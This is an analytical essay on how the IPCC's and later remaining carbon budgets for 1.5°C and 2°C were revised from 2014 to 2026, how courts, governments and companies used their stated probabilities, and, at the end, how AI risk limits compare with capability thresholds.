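The IPCC's 2014 Synthesis Report gave a remaining budget of about 250 GtCO2 from the start of 2015 for a 66 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C. The 66 percent was the share of climate models in which warming stayed below 1.5°C until people had emitted 615 billion tonnes of carbon since 1870. By the end of 2014 people had emitted about 545 billion tonnes, which left 70 billion tonnes of carbon, or roughly 260 GtCO2.

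In *Did 1.5°C suddenly get easier?*, Glen Peters, research director at the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, explained why this looked wrong. He calculated that the budget would run out by about 2022. But the world had warmed by about 1.0°C and was warming by at most 0.25°C per decade, so the next half a degree would take around 20 years. Twenty years of emissions came to about 800 GtCO2.

The IPCC's method subtracted past emissions from a total budget, and both numbers were large and uncertain. The estimate of past emissions had a standard deviation of 75 billion tonnes of carbon, more than the 70 billion that remained. The models had also diverged from the real climate. Millar, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2017), in *Emission budgets and pathways consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 °C*, put human-caused warming in 2015 at 0.93°C. The average model was already more than 0.3°C warmer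 than that when its cumulative emissions reached the real 2015 total. The IPCC's method treated this extra warming as if it had really happened, so errors in simulating the past reduced the remaining budget.

Millar and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the IPCC's own budgets, restarted the count from the present and asked how much CO2 people could emit before the models showed a further 0.6°C of warming. In two-thirds of the models, warming stayed within that limit if emissions from 2015 were no more than about 750 GtCO2 with no cuts in other gases, or about 890 GtCO2 with ambitious cuts. The larger figure was more than three times the IPCC's budget.

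### The dispute in 2017

Mail Online reported the paper under the headline "Fear of global warming is exaggerated, say scientists", according to The Independent's *Have scientists really admitted climate change sceptics are right?* Several newspapers took the 0.3°C gap to mean that climate models had greatly overestimated warming. Millar and the other authors rejected this reading. They said emissions would have to start falling immediately and reach zero in less than 40 years, even with the larger budget.

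Hausfather (2017), in *Factcheck*, examined where the 0.3°C gap came from. Millar and colleagues had compared observations for 2015 with model results for about 2020, because the models took until then to reach the same cumulative emissions. That comparison makes sense for a carbon budget, but it is a poor test of whether models predict temperature correctly. Comparing observations and models for the same year reduced the gap to 0.17°C. Most of the rest came from the use of HadCRUT, a British temperature record with little coverage of the fast-warming Arctic. With the Berkeley Earth record, which fills in the missing areas, the gap was 0.01°C.

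The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2017), in *Is there really still a chance for staying below 1.5 °C global warming?*, agreed with starting from the present but thought the resulting budget was too large, for two main reasons:

- If the Berkeley Earth record was right, only 0.4°C of warming remained before the limit, which cut the budget from 890 to about 560 GtCO2.
- The calculation counted emissions only until the models crossed the limit, when some warming was still to come.

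Rahmstorf added that a pre-industrial baseline of 1400–1800 would use up another 0.2°C and leave almost no budget.

Later work supports Rahmstorf on the temperature record. Forster and colleagues recalculated human-caused warming for 2017 with current data and methods and got 1.12°C. At the recent rate of warming, that implies about 1.07°C in 2015, well above the 0.93°C that Millar and colleagues had used. But every IPCC budget from 2018 onwards has used Millar and colleagues' method of starting from recent warming instead of relying on models to reproduce the past.

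### The IPCC's revisions in 2018 and 2021

In its 2018 special report on 1.5°C, the IPCC gave budgets of 580 GtCO2 for a 50 percent chance and 420 GtCO2 for a 67 percent chance, counted from the start of 2018. By then, about 760 of the 890 GtCO2 in Millar and colleagues' budget would have remained, and about 125 of the 250 GtCO2 in the IPCC's original budget. The IPCC had adopted the new starting point, but its 67 percent budget included less than half of the increase.

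The 2021 budgets, counted from the start of 2020, were 500 GtCO2 for a 50 percent chance and 400 for a 67 percent chance. Two years of emissions explain the whole change in the 50 percent budget. The 67 percent budget fell by only 20 GtCO2 while people emitted more than 80, so scientists had in effect raised it by about 60. Rogelj traces the revisions term by term:

- Scientists lowered their estimate of warming up to 2006–2015 from 0.97°C to 0.94°C. This added about 65 GtCO2 to the 50 percent budget and 50 to the 67 percent budget.
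- They narrowed the range for the TCRE from 0.22–0.68°C to 0.27–0.63°C per 1,000 GtCO2. The central value stayed the same, so the 50 percent budget did not change, but the 67 percent budget grew by about 50 GtCO2.
- They updated the effects of dozens of other gases and pollutants. By coincidence, these updates cancelled out.
- They included extra Earth system feedbacks in the main figures for the first time, which removed about 11 GtCO2.

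The separate effects don't add up exactly to the published changes, partly because the 2021 table rounds to the nearest 50 GtCO2.

The narrower TCRE range raised only the budgets that gave better than even odds of meeting the temperature limit, because scientists had become more confident that the highest TCRE values were wrong.

The 2021 budget for an even chance was about 300 GtCO2 larger than in the 2014 figures, after allowing for emissions in between. Rogelj attributes the increase mainly to methods that stop errors in modelling the past from carrying over into projections of the future.

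### Aerosols and recent warming

The 2021 figures soon needed another revision. According to Lamboll and colleagues, the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions noted that updated estimates of non-CO2 warming would reduce the 1.5°C budget by about 100 GtCO2, or a fifth, but it did not print a new table. The 2021 table remained the IPCC's best-known set of budgets even though another part of the same assessment had found its 1.5°C figure too high.

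The reduction came from a new version of MAGICC, one of the simple climate models used for budgets. Its developers had changed the historical aerosol emissions used to calibrate it. The new version assigned aerosols a larger cooling effect, so more hidden warming would emerge as people burned less coal and oil. The extra warming was only about 0.05°C, but equivalent to more than 100 GtCO2. An update to a second model, FaIR, had a similar but smaller effect. Lamboll and colleagues' central budget of about 250 GtCO2 from January 2023 reflects both updates.

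Unusually high temperatures then raised the estimate of warming to date. The 2025 edition of the annual climate update by Forster and colleagues put the budget for a 50% chance at 130 GtCO2 from the start of 2025, and the 2026 edition gave the same figure from the start of 2026.

The table shows the estimated budgets for 1.5°C in GtCO2, adjusted to a common start date using emissions of about 42 GtCO2 a year. The 2014 and 2017 percentages are shares of models, while the later ones come from the TCRE.

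| Estimate | Start date | 50% | 66–67% | 50%, counted from 2020 | 66–67%, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2014 | 2015 | – | 250 | 200 | 40 |
| Millar and colleagues, 2017, with ambitious cuts in other gases | 2015 | 1,110 | 890 | 900 | 680 |
| IPCC, 2018 | 2018 | 580 | 420 | 500 | 340 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2020 | 500 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| Lamboll and colleagues, 2023 | 2023 | 250 | – | 375 | – |
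| Annual update, 2025 | 2025 | 130 | – | 340 | – |
| Annual update, 2026 | 2026 | 130 | 80 | 380 | 330 |

The large disagreements came before 2018. Since then, estimates of the budget for an even chance have stayed between about 340 and 500 GtCO2, measured from the common start date. That range is still wide, given that the world emits 42 GtCO2 a year.

### Where did 370 GtCO2 go?

The published budget for an even chance fell from 500 GtCO2 in the 2021 report to 130 in the 2026 update. Forster and colleagues explain the fall of about 370 as follows:

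| Cause | Reduction (GtCO2) |
|---|---|
| CO2 emitted from 2020 to 2025 | about 250 |
| Larger estimated effect of declining aerosols | about 100 |
| Newer set of emissions scenarios | about 10 |
| Higher estimate of warming to date | a few tens |

The parts are rounded, so they add up to slightly more than the total. Emissions account for about two-thirds of the fall and revisions for the other third.

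The 67 percent budget fell by less, from 400 to 80 GtCO2, because it uses a higher TCRE, so the same loss of allowed warming removes fewer tonnes. For 2°C, the 50 percent budget fell by 300 GtCO2, from 1,350 to 1,050, and emissions explain about 250 of that.

### A year of emissions, but the same budget

The 1.5°C budget stayed at 130 GtCO2 between the 2025 and 2026 editions, even though people emitted about 42 GtCO2 in 2025. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), the public dashboard for these figures, attributes this to a smaller than expected rise in estimated human-caused warming. Forster and colleagues say part of the reason is that a new version of the HadCRUT temperature dataset slightly lowered the estimate of past warming.

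The inputs to the two calculations show how this worked.

| Input for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Warming to date | 1.24°C | 1.24°C |
| Future non-CO2 warming | 0.11°C | 0.10°C |
| Warming still allowed from CO2 | 0.15°C | 0.16°C |
| Equivalent CO2 from the reference point | about 340 GtCO2 | about 360 GtCO2 |
| Recent emissions and feedbacks to subtract | 211 GtCO2 | 220 GtCO2 |
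| Published budget | 130 GtCO2 | 130 GtCO2 |

Each edition moves the ten-year average for past warming forward by one year. At the current rate of warming, that should raise the estimate of warming to date by nearly 0.03°C, equivalent to about 60 GtCO2, but the estimate used in these calculations did not rise.

However, the 2025 edition put human-caused warming for 2015–2024 at 1.22°C in its section on the causes of warming but used 1.24°C in its budget calculation. With 1.22°C, the 2025 budget would have been about 170 GtCO2, and the drop to 130 GtCO2 a year later would have matched a normal year of emissions. The budget may therefore have stayed the same more because of the input chosen in 2025 than because of any good news about the climate. The 0.02°C difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in past warming, but it changed the budget by about a year of global emissions.

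### Testing the 2021 percentages in hindsight

In 2021, the IPCC gave a central estimate of 500 GtCO2 from 2020 and a probability of about two-thirds that the true budget was between 300 and 900. The 2026 central estimate, counted from the same date, is about 380 GtCO2, which is inside that range but below the 400 GtCO2 that the IPCC had listed for a 67 percent chance.

The world has emitted about 250 GtCO2 since 2020, so a government that adopted the 400 GtCO2 budget as a global goal in 2021 would have 150 left at the start of 2026. In the 2026 table, 150 GtCO2 lies between the budgets for a 50 and a 33 percent chance, and interpolating gives a chance of about 46 percent. The table below repeats this calculation for other budgets, assuming that the world emits all of what remains.

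| Budget adopted in 2021 (GtCO2 from 2020) | Limit | Chance stated in 2021 | Left at the start of 2026 (GtCO2) | Chance on the 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.5°C | 83% | 50 | 77% |
| 400 | 1.5°C | 67% | 150 | 46% |
| 500 | 1.5°C | 50% | 250 | 28% |
| 900 | 2.0°C | 83% | 650 | 86% |
| 1,150 | 2.0°C | 67% | 900 | 63% |
| 1,350 | 2.0°C | 50% | 1,100 | 47% |

Someone who chose the 67 percent budget for 1.5°C and kept to it would now have a slightly less than even chance of staying within that limit. The changes in the science have affected the 2°C budgets much less, because more warming remains before that limit.

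This does not show that the IPCC's probabilities were wrong. Probabilities are well calibrated if about 67 percent of outcomes given a 67 percent chance happen, over many cases, and one revision is too few to test that. Nor was this revision surprising, since the 2021 figures implied roughly a 30 percent chance that the true budget was below 380 GtCO2. The 2026 figure is itself an estimate of the true budget, with a wide range, and the next revision could move it back up.

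Another reason the revision provides little evidence about calibration is that the percentages in both tables come from the same range for the TCRE. The odds fell because scientists changed their estimates of aerosols and past warming, so the revision would look the same whether the 2021 range was too wide, too narrow or exactly right.

In five years, changes to the other inputs cut the 50 percent budget by about 120 GtCO2, more than the 100 GtCO2 that separated the 50 and 67 percent budgets in 2021. Anyone who had chosen the smaller budget for its better odds lost the whole benefit to these changes, which the stated odds mostly left out. In the 2021 study that combined most of the physical uncertainties, the budget for a 67 percent chance was only 230 GtCO2, which would have left room for a revision of this size.

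Predictions over shorter periods can be tested more directly, because the outcome arrives within years. When Millar and his co-authors answered the newspapers in 2017, they cited an IPCC prediction from 2013 that temperatures in the 2020s would be 0.9°C to 1.3°C above pre-industrial levels. Human-caused warming in 2025 was 1.37°C, already above the top of that range. But new data and methods have raised estimates of past warming by about 0.1°C since 2018, so some of the excess reflects better measurement of warming that had already happened.

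### Should the limit move when the science does?

The revisions led some researchers to argue that carbon budgets are a poor guide for policy. In 2018, Peters and Oliver Geden of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs each published a commentary making this case, but their objections differed.

Geden was mainly concerned with how governments use uncertainty. "Governments know the practical value of imprecision", Geden wrote, as quoted by Harvey (2018) in *Here’s how the ‘carbon budget’ is causing problems*. It is easier to see that a government has missed a target when the target is precise, whereas a debate over the size of the budget lets leaders keep saying that there is still time. For many of them, Geden told Harvey, "it seems always to be five minutes to midnight". Geden wanted scientists to say that 1.5°C was not plausible unless governments took certain steps,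 rather than that it was still feasible if they did. The same evidence can support both statements, but the first makes inaction harder to defend.

Peters thought a single number gave a false impression of the science. In Energi og Klima's *Beyond carbon budgets*, he compared 13 scenarios for returning warming to below 1.5°C by 2100, all run through the same simple climate model. The budget depended on cuts in other gases and on whether one counted emissions until warming first crossed the limit, until it peaked, or until 2100. People could therefore get a larger or smaller budget by choosing a different definition, sometimes without realising it.

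Peters had also warned in 2017 that if governments relied on Millar and colleagues' larger budget and learned five or ten years later that it was too high, they might have lost any chance of meeting 1.5°C or even 2°C. Under the 2026 figures, about 430 of the 890 GtCO2 that Millar and colleagues allowed from 2015 would still be left, and emitting it would give only about a 12 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C.

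The opposite mistake, setting a budget too low, is easier to repair. The 2014 budget of 250 GtCO2 ran out around the start of 2021. A world that had kept to it would have cut emissions faster than it needed to, at considerable cost, but could have relaxed its plans once scientists corrected the figure. This is a good reason to require stronger evidence for loosening a limit than for tightening one. Millar and colleagues recommended stronger early cuts as a hedge against the climate responding more strongly than expected.

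Geden and Peters both preferred dates for reaching net zero emissions. A date is easy to understand, a government can adopt one for its own country, and it does not change whenever someone revises a temperature record. But a date by itself does not limit total emissions. Suppose the world reaches net zero at the end of 2050. If emissions fall in a straight line from 2026, they add up to about 525 GtCO2, which gives nearly an even chance of staying within 1.7°C. If they stay level until the end of 2040 and then fall to zero over ten years, the total is 840 GtCO2, which gives an even chance of staying within about 1.9°C. To know which path it is on, a government needs something like a carbon budget.

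Other researchers wanted to keep budgets but make the revisions easier to follow, as the 2019 method of Rogelj and colleagues does. Matthews, Tokarska and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunities and challenges in using remaining carbon budgets to guide climate policy*, also recommended calculating budgets in a traceable and transparent way. With a fixed method and published inputs, readers can tell how much of a change in the budget comes from CO2 emissions and how much from changes in scientific opinion. They can also find problems, such as the two different values for past warming in the 2025 edition. When the budget jumped in 2017, by contrast, specialists had to work out the causes through blog posts and emails to the authors.

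Publishing the reasons for a revised budget does not stop governments from welcoming an increase and ignoring a cut. Climate Analytics (2018), a climate policy institute, rejected the idea that larger budgets had given the world "more time", and argued that emissions still had to halve by 2030. A fixed method can also preserve a weakness, such as a stated probability that covers only uncertainty in the TCRE. But replacing the budget with a date would solve neither problem, because someone would still have to choose the date based on the same uncertain science.

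How often a limit should change also depends on how much of it is left. Between 2021 and 2026, scientific revisions reduced the 50 percent budget for 2°C by about 4 percent, not counting emissions. Governments could have kept the 2021 figure, subtracted their emissions and stayed close to the current estimate. For 1.5°C, the revisions removed about 24 percent of the original budget. Another reduction of the same size would remove 120 of the remaining 130 GtCO2.

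## What did governments, courts and companies do with the probabilities?

Most users of the IPCC's carbon budgets chose those giving a 50 or 67 percent chance of staying within a temperature limit, and they often left out the percentage when they summarised their results. Courts have examined the budgets most closely, but they have scrutinised temperature limits and national shares much more than the probabilities.

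### "Who would hold the pen"

Before the UN climate talks in Warsaw in November 2013, Christiana Figueres, who ran the UN's climate secretariat, ruled out carbon budgets as a basis for negotiation. According to Climate Home News' *Figueres*, she called them a good scientific exercise but thought they would be politically very difficult to negotiate. "I don't know who would hold the pen", she said, meaning who would write down each country's share.

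That objection would have been the same at 50, 66 or 90 percent. *Warsaw Talks Ignore IPCC 'Carbon Budget' Approach* (Freedman, 2013) reported that the IPCC's new budget gave at least a 66 percent chance of limiting warming to 2°C. After accounting for other gases, the budget was about 790 billion tonnes of carbon since the start of the industrial era. People had emitted 515 billion tonnes by 2011, which left 275 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 1,010 billion tonnes of CO2.

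Myles Allen told Freedman that negotiators disliked the implications of a fixed total. Developing countries wanted industrialised countries to make most of the cuts, but under a fixed total they too would have to start cutting earlier than planned. Dave Frame, who had worked with Allen on the 2009 study, thought negotiators had long avoided this problem by comparing short-term pledges without adding them up.

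Figueres did use the same science at a coal industry conference in Warsaw that month, telling companies that most coal reserves would have to stay in the ground unless every plant captured its CO2. Two years later, the Paris Agreement let each country set its own pledge without having to say what share of the global budget the pledge would use, or what probability that budget was based on.

### The German court and the 6.7 GtCO2 budget

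Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) gave the most detailed judicial treatment of a carbon budget in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). Several groups, including German teenagers and people in Bangladesh and Nepal, had challenged Germany's 2019 climate law. The law required greenhouse gas emissions to fall 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 and limited how much each sector could emit in the years until then.

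Germany's constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life. The court held that the legislature had made this duty specific by writing the Paris temperature limits into the climate law. To test the permitted emissions against those limits, the judges had to convert the limits from degrees of warming into tonnes of emissions.

They used a calculation by the German Advisory Council on the Environment, a separate body from the council that proposed a global budget in 2009. The Advisory Council had started from the IPCC's 2018 figures, chosen a limit of 1.75°C with a 67 percent chance of meeting it, and based Germany's share on its 1.1 percent of the world's population, which gave a national budget of 6.7 GtCO2 from 2020.

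The law allowed Germany to emit about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030, of which a little over 6 billion would be CO2. That would leave less than 1 billion tonnes of the 6.7 billion tonne CO2 budget, barely enough for another year. The court concluded that Germany would almost certainly exceed the budget.

It upheld the 2030 target all the same, because it considered the budget too uncertain to decide the case. The judges went through the margins that the IPCC had published in 2018:

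- 400 GtCO2 in either direction for the climate's response to emissions
- 250 in either direction for past warming
- 250 in either direction for future cuts in other gases
- up to 100 less for carbon and methane from permafrost and wetlands

The judges called these uncertainties "considerable" compared with a budget of 420 GtCO2 for a 67 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Germany's share of the total was also uncertain because it depended on a view of what was fair. The judges therefore declined to use 6.7 GtCO2 as an "exact numerical benchmark".

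The federal government had gone further and argued that the uncertainties were too large to draw any conclusions. The court rejected this for two reasons. The true budget could as easily be smaller than the estimate as larger, so the uncertainty did not justify emitting more. And where damage might be serious or irreversible, the constitution requires lawmakers to consider even indications of danger, if they are reliable enough. The IPCC's estimates met that test because they came from a quality-controlled review of the research. Lawmakers therefore had to take the budget into account, but the court would not strike down a target merely because the emissions it allowed would probably exceed the budget.

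The court held the uncertainty against the government when it considered the years after 2030. Germany could still reach climate neutrality without extreme restrictions on people's lives if the true budget was several billion tonnes larger than estimated, but if it was no larger than estimated, the young complainants would face cuts that the court considered unreasonable by present standards. The judges could not tell which case was true, so they required the legislature to prepare for the worse one. They found the law partly unconstitutional because it lacked sufficient detail on reductions after 2030, and they gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to correct it.

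The judges repeated the 67 percent when they cited the budget, but they did not discuss whether a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit was acceptable. They did examine the advisers' other choice, a limit of 1.75°C, and wrote that it was not "particularly stringent" because the law also called for efforts to reach 1.5°C.

A different probability could have changed the case's central comparison. In the IPCC's 2021 table, the carbon budget for 1.7°C falls by 150 GtCO2 when the probability of staying within that limit rises from 50 to 67 percent, and by another 150 GtCO2 when it rises from 67 to 83 percent. Germany's 1.1 percent share of each reduction is about 1.7 GtCO2. The table below applies this change to the advisers' figure.

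| Chance of staying below the limit | Approximate German budget from 2020 (GtCO2) | Left after the CO2 allowed by 2030 (GtCO2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| 67% | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| 83% | 5.1 | −1.1 |

One of the court's reasons for upholding the target was that the permitted emissions would largely use up the budget without exceeding it. If the budget had been calculated for a probability of 83 percent, those emissions would have exceeded it by about a fifth. The court might still have upheld the target because it considered the budget so uncertain, but it would have had to rely on that uncertainty alone.

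The German parliament passed a stricter climate law in June 2021. According to Germanwatch's *Klimaverfassungsbeschwerde Infoblatt*, a fact sheet from an environmental group, the court had suggested the budget approach to politicians in its ruling without making it binding. The fact sheet's definition of a CO2 budget includes warming limits of 1.5°C and 1.7°C but no probability.

### Strasbourg and The Hague

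An association of older Swiss women, who are especially vulnerable to heatwaves, was more open about the odds. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), at the European Court of Human Rights, it presented two national budgets for 1.5°C, both based on equal emissions per person: 0.44 GtCO2 from 2020 for a 67 percent chance, and 0.33 GtCO2 for an 83 percent chance. Under its planned cuts, Switzerland would use up the larger budget around 2034 and the smaller one around 2030.

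The judges had both figures, so they could see that the complaint did not depend on requiring a high probability. A budget based on an even chance would have allowed Switzerland 0.55 GtCO2, which would have lasted until about 2040 on the same path, still a decade before the country's net-zero date.

The court quoted both budgets and ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because the country had never quantified its emissions limit. The Swiss government had argued that no established method existed for calculating a national budget, but the judges were not convinced and cited the German ruling. They required European states to set a remaining carbon budget "or another equivalent method of quantification", but did not specify a probability.

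The legal scholar Chris Hilson writes in Verfassungsblog's *The Meaning of Carbon Budget within a Wide Margin of Appreciation* (2024) that "carbon budget" has two meanings in climate law. One is a cap on emissions that a state derives from its own targets, as in the United Kingdom. The other is a state's fair share of what the whole world can emit within a temperature limit. Hilson thinks the court probably meant the first. A state can calculate such a budget by adding up its planned emissions, without choosing a probability of meeting the 1.5°C limit.

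This ambiguity weakened enforcement. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe body that supervises compliance with the court's judgments, asked Switzerland for a quantification "through a carbon budget or otherwise". In September 2025, the Committee said that it was not in a position to decide how to calculate a national budget, according to KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz's *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2026). The association reports that Switzerland still had not calculated a budget by December 2025. The government had instead projected the country's emissions. The association objects that this projection shows how much of the global budget Switzerland intends to claim, not how much it is entitled to.

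The association quotes Reto Burkard, Switzerland's top climate official, as saying in October 2025 that the country would miss even its own 2030 targets "massively". Projects abroad were supposed to supply 34 million tonnes of reductions but had delivered 13,649 tonnes.

In the Netherlands, Greenpeace sued the state on behalf of the inhabitants of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. In its *Pleading notes mitigation part* (2025), Greenpeace told the judges that "only a budget of 130 gigatonnes" remained for limiting warming to 1.5°C. The sentence omits that this budget gives a 50 percent chance of staying within that limit. The table directly below it lists budgets for five probabilities, including 30 gigatonnes of CO2 for an 83 percent chance.

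The Hague District Court ruled in January 2026 that Dutch climate policy breached the rights of Bonaire's residents. The judges faulted the state for not clearly quantifying its remaining emissions budget and for not explaining why it was fair for Dutch emissions per person to remain well above the global average (Elbert de Jong and Harro van Asselt, *The Bonaire Climate Case*, Verfassungsblog, 2026). The court ordered new targets within 18 months but did not prescribe figures (Clifford Chance, *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights*, 2026).

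According to de Jong and van Asselt, scientific uncertainty played little part in the decision because the judges only had to find the existing targets inadequate. It had mattered far more in an earlier Dutch case, in which campaigners wanted the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by a stated percentage. Uncertainty about the right percentage was a crucial reason that part of their claim failed on appeal. A court can require a government to justify its targets without choosing a probability itself, but it would have to choose one to derive a target from a global budget.

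### Companies and energy planners

Outside the courts, 50 percent became the working standard for 1.5°C. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, designed its 2021 scenario for net zero emissions by 2050 to fit the IPCC's 50 percent budget of 500 GtCO2. When it announced the scenario, the agency said it would give the world "an even chance" of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The scenario's name mentions only net zero and the year. Later editions kept the name, although warming in them passes 1.5°C for a time before coming back down.

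The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, also used the 500 GtCO2 budget for its 2021 net-zero standard. Its technical documents include the budget's 50 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but a company that passes the check normally advertises a target "aligned with 1.5°C". Customers and investors can't tell the odds from that phrase. The odds also depend on the rest of the world making similar cuts, which no company can promise.

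In 2023, the EU's scientific advisory board on climate change recommended that the EU cut its net emissions to 90 to 95 percent below 1990 levels by 2040 and keep to a budget of 11 to 14 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases for 2030–2050. The board worked from scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot. This class of scenarios requires a better than even chance of staying below 1.5°C only in the year 2100. The board's headline recommendations don't state a chance of success.

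All three organisations took their probabilities from the IPCC's budgets or scenario classes, so their results are easy to compare with one another and with the research. But using the IPCC's probabilities does not explain why an energy ministry, a shareholder or the EU should accept an even chance of failure.

### Dividing the budget among countries

Setting a national budget requires deciding how to share the global one, and physics doesn't determine that either. The German court found that the constitution prescribes no method, but that Germany could not choose its share arbitrarily and had to set it in a way that encourages other countries to trust it to do its part.

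The table below shows how much Germany's share depends on the method used to divide the budget. It uses the IPCC's 2021 budgets for 1.7°C, counted from 2020, and figures from the German ruling, which says Germany has 1.1 percent of the world's population and accounts for about 2 percent of current CO2 emissions and 4.6 percent of past emissions. The last row adds the remaining budget to all CO2 emitted since 1850, gives Germany an equal share per person of that total, and subtracts what Germany has already emitted.

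| Method | German budget at 50% (GtCO2) | At 67% (GtCO2) | At 83% (GtCO2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of current emissions | 17 | 14 | 11 |
| Share of population | 9.4 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Share of population, counting past emissions | −74 | −76 | −78 |

Raising the probability from 50 to 67 percent reduces Germany's budget by 18 percent, whether the global budget is shared by current emissions or by population. Switching from current emissions to population reduces it by 45 percent. Germany's budget for an 83 percent chance under the first method is therefore larger than its budget for a 50 percent chance under the second. If past emissions are counted, Germany has no budget at any of these probabilities.

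Switzerland's case shows the same pattern. With a probability of 83 percent instead of 67, its budget would run out four years sooner. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that the women's association cited, also considered fairness to other countries and concluded that Switzerland's emissions in 2030 should be 160 to more than 200 percent below their 1990 level. A country can only achieve that by removing CO2 or paying for cuts elsewhere. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, notes that under some sharing principles most developed countries have used up all or nearly all of their fair share.

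The sharing method also affects whether the stated probability is correct. Suppose that one group of countries has a quarter of the world's people and produces half of its emissions. If these countries claim a share of the budget based on emissions and the rest of the world claims a share based on population, each government could defend its own calculation, but together they would claim 50 plus 75 percent, or 125 percent of the budget. If every country describes its plan as its share of the 67 percent budget for 1.7°C, the plans add up to 875 GtCO2 instead of 700, and the actual chance of staying within 1.7°C is slightly below 50 percent.

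### Did the budgets bind anyone?

At current emissions, the budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C will last about three years. Forster and colleagues report that total greenhouse gas emissions reached a record 56.8 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2024. By the end of 2025, the world had emitted more than half of the roughly 1,010 billion tonnes of CO2 that remained for 2°C when Figueres kept budgets out of the talks.

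Emissions might have been higher without published budgets, so these totals do not prove that the budgets had no effect. The budgets may have influenced net zero dates, company targets and the German law of 2021. But no country had agreed to keep to a share of the global budget, and a higher stated probability would not have changed that.

Some national caps, including the UK's, are legally binding. These are budgets of Hilson's first kind, expressed in tonnes. The probabilities behind the UK's caps appeared in the supporting analysis, where few voters would have seen them.

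Stating the odds made it easier to challenge a government's choices. Anderson and Bows could compare what ministers promised with the risk they accepted in their policies. The Swiss women could show that their country's plans failed at two different probabilities. Anyone can recalculate the German budget for an 83 percent chance and see that the permitted emissions would have exceeded it. If the IPCC had published a single tonnage for each temperature limit, critics would have had to estimate the odds themselves before objecting to them.

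Governments could ignore such objections unless a court or a parliament required an answer. The German court required one about the years after 2030, but not about the 67 percent probability. The Dutch order could lead a court to review the probability as well. De Jong and van Asselt explain that if Greenpeace disputes the new targets, a court can review the choices on which the state based them. Those choices will include the probability if the state derives its targets from a global carbon budget.

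## Do existing limits on AI risk say how sure one must be?

The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI and the safety policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are two of the most detailed sets of rules in use. Neither states a maximum probability of catastrophic harm, or how sure a developer must be of staying below one. Both rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are limits on what an AI system can do, and on words such as "acceptable" and "strong". Critics of AI companies therefore have much less to calculate with than critics of climate policy, who could recalculate a carbon budget for better odds because the IPCC had published the odds.

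### Risk limits and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes the two kinds of limit. A risk limit, which the paper calls a risk threshold, might allow a new AI system to raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by at most a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold requires extra safeguards once a system has a specified ability, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

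Other industries have long used risk limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Limits differ widely between regulators, even for the same harm. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a British rule on transporting dangerous substances treats a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while a Swiss rule for tunnels and fixed installations sets that threshold at 1 in a billion. The Dutch nuclear limit falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, from a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths to 1 in a billion for one with 1,000.

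A risk limit also needs to state the period and the scenarios it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit the business cycle of AI companies, but it would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. US regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total hardly changed, but anyone who compared only 30 with 100 would think the rule had become three times looser.

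In principle, Koessler and colleagues prefer risk limits because they address harm directly. They recommend that companies first choose a risk limit, then model the steps that lead from an AI system's capabilities to harm, and set the capability threshold at the point where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Climate scientists work in the same order when they turn a temperature limit and a probability into a carbon budget. If a company sets a capability threshold without first choosing a risk limit, nobody can tell how much risk the company accepts, and a tonnage without a probability has the same defect.

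Koessler and colleagues nevertheless advised companies to base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds and to treat risk limits as one consideration among several. Risk is hard to estimate because AI has caused few large accidents to learn from, researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail, and companies know what their models can do but governments know more about potential attackers. A risk limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. To make it harder to skew the estimate, they suggested asking separate assessors about each step towards a harm. For a biological attack, one assessor could judge how much an AI system helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and so on through to its release.

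Dividing the work this way makes an estimate harder to manipulate, but it doesn't make it precise. Suppose five assessors each give one step a 20 percent chance of success, assuming the earlier steps succeed, and each could be wrong by a factor of two. Multiplying the five probabilities gives about 1 in 3,100. If the errors are independent and partly cancel, the range runs from about 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 660. If all five assessors err in the same direction, it runs from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. The central estimate is below a risk limit of 1 in 1,000, but both ranges extend above it, so the assessors could not rule out a breach.

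Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects to thinking of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrict their models. This is a good reason not to treat one person's estimate of that probability as fixed, but a risk limit doesn't require a fixed probability. The 67 percent attached to a carbon budget applies only if people keep to the budget. A risk estimate for an AI system could similarly be conditional on a stated set of safeguards.

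### What the current rules require

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in June 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies based on capability thresholds. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model could do. None of the companies appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept.

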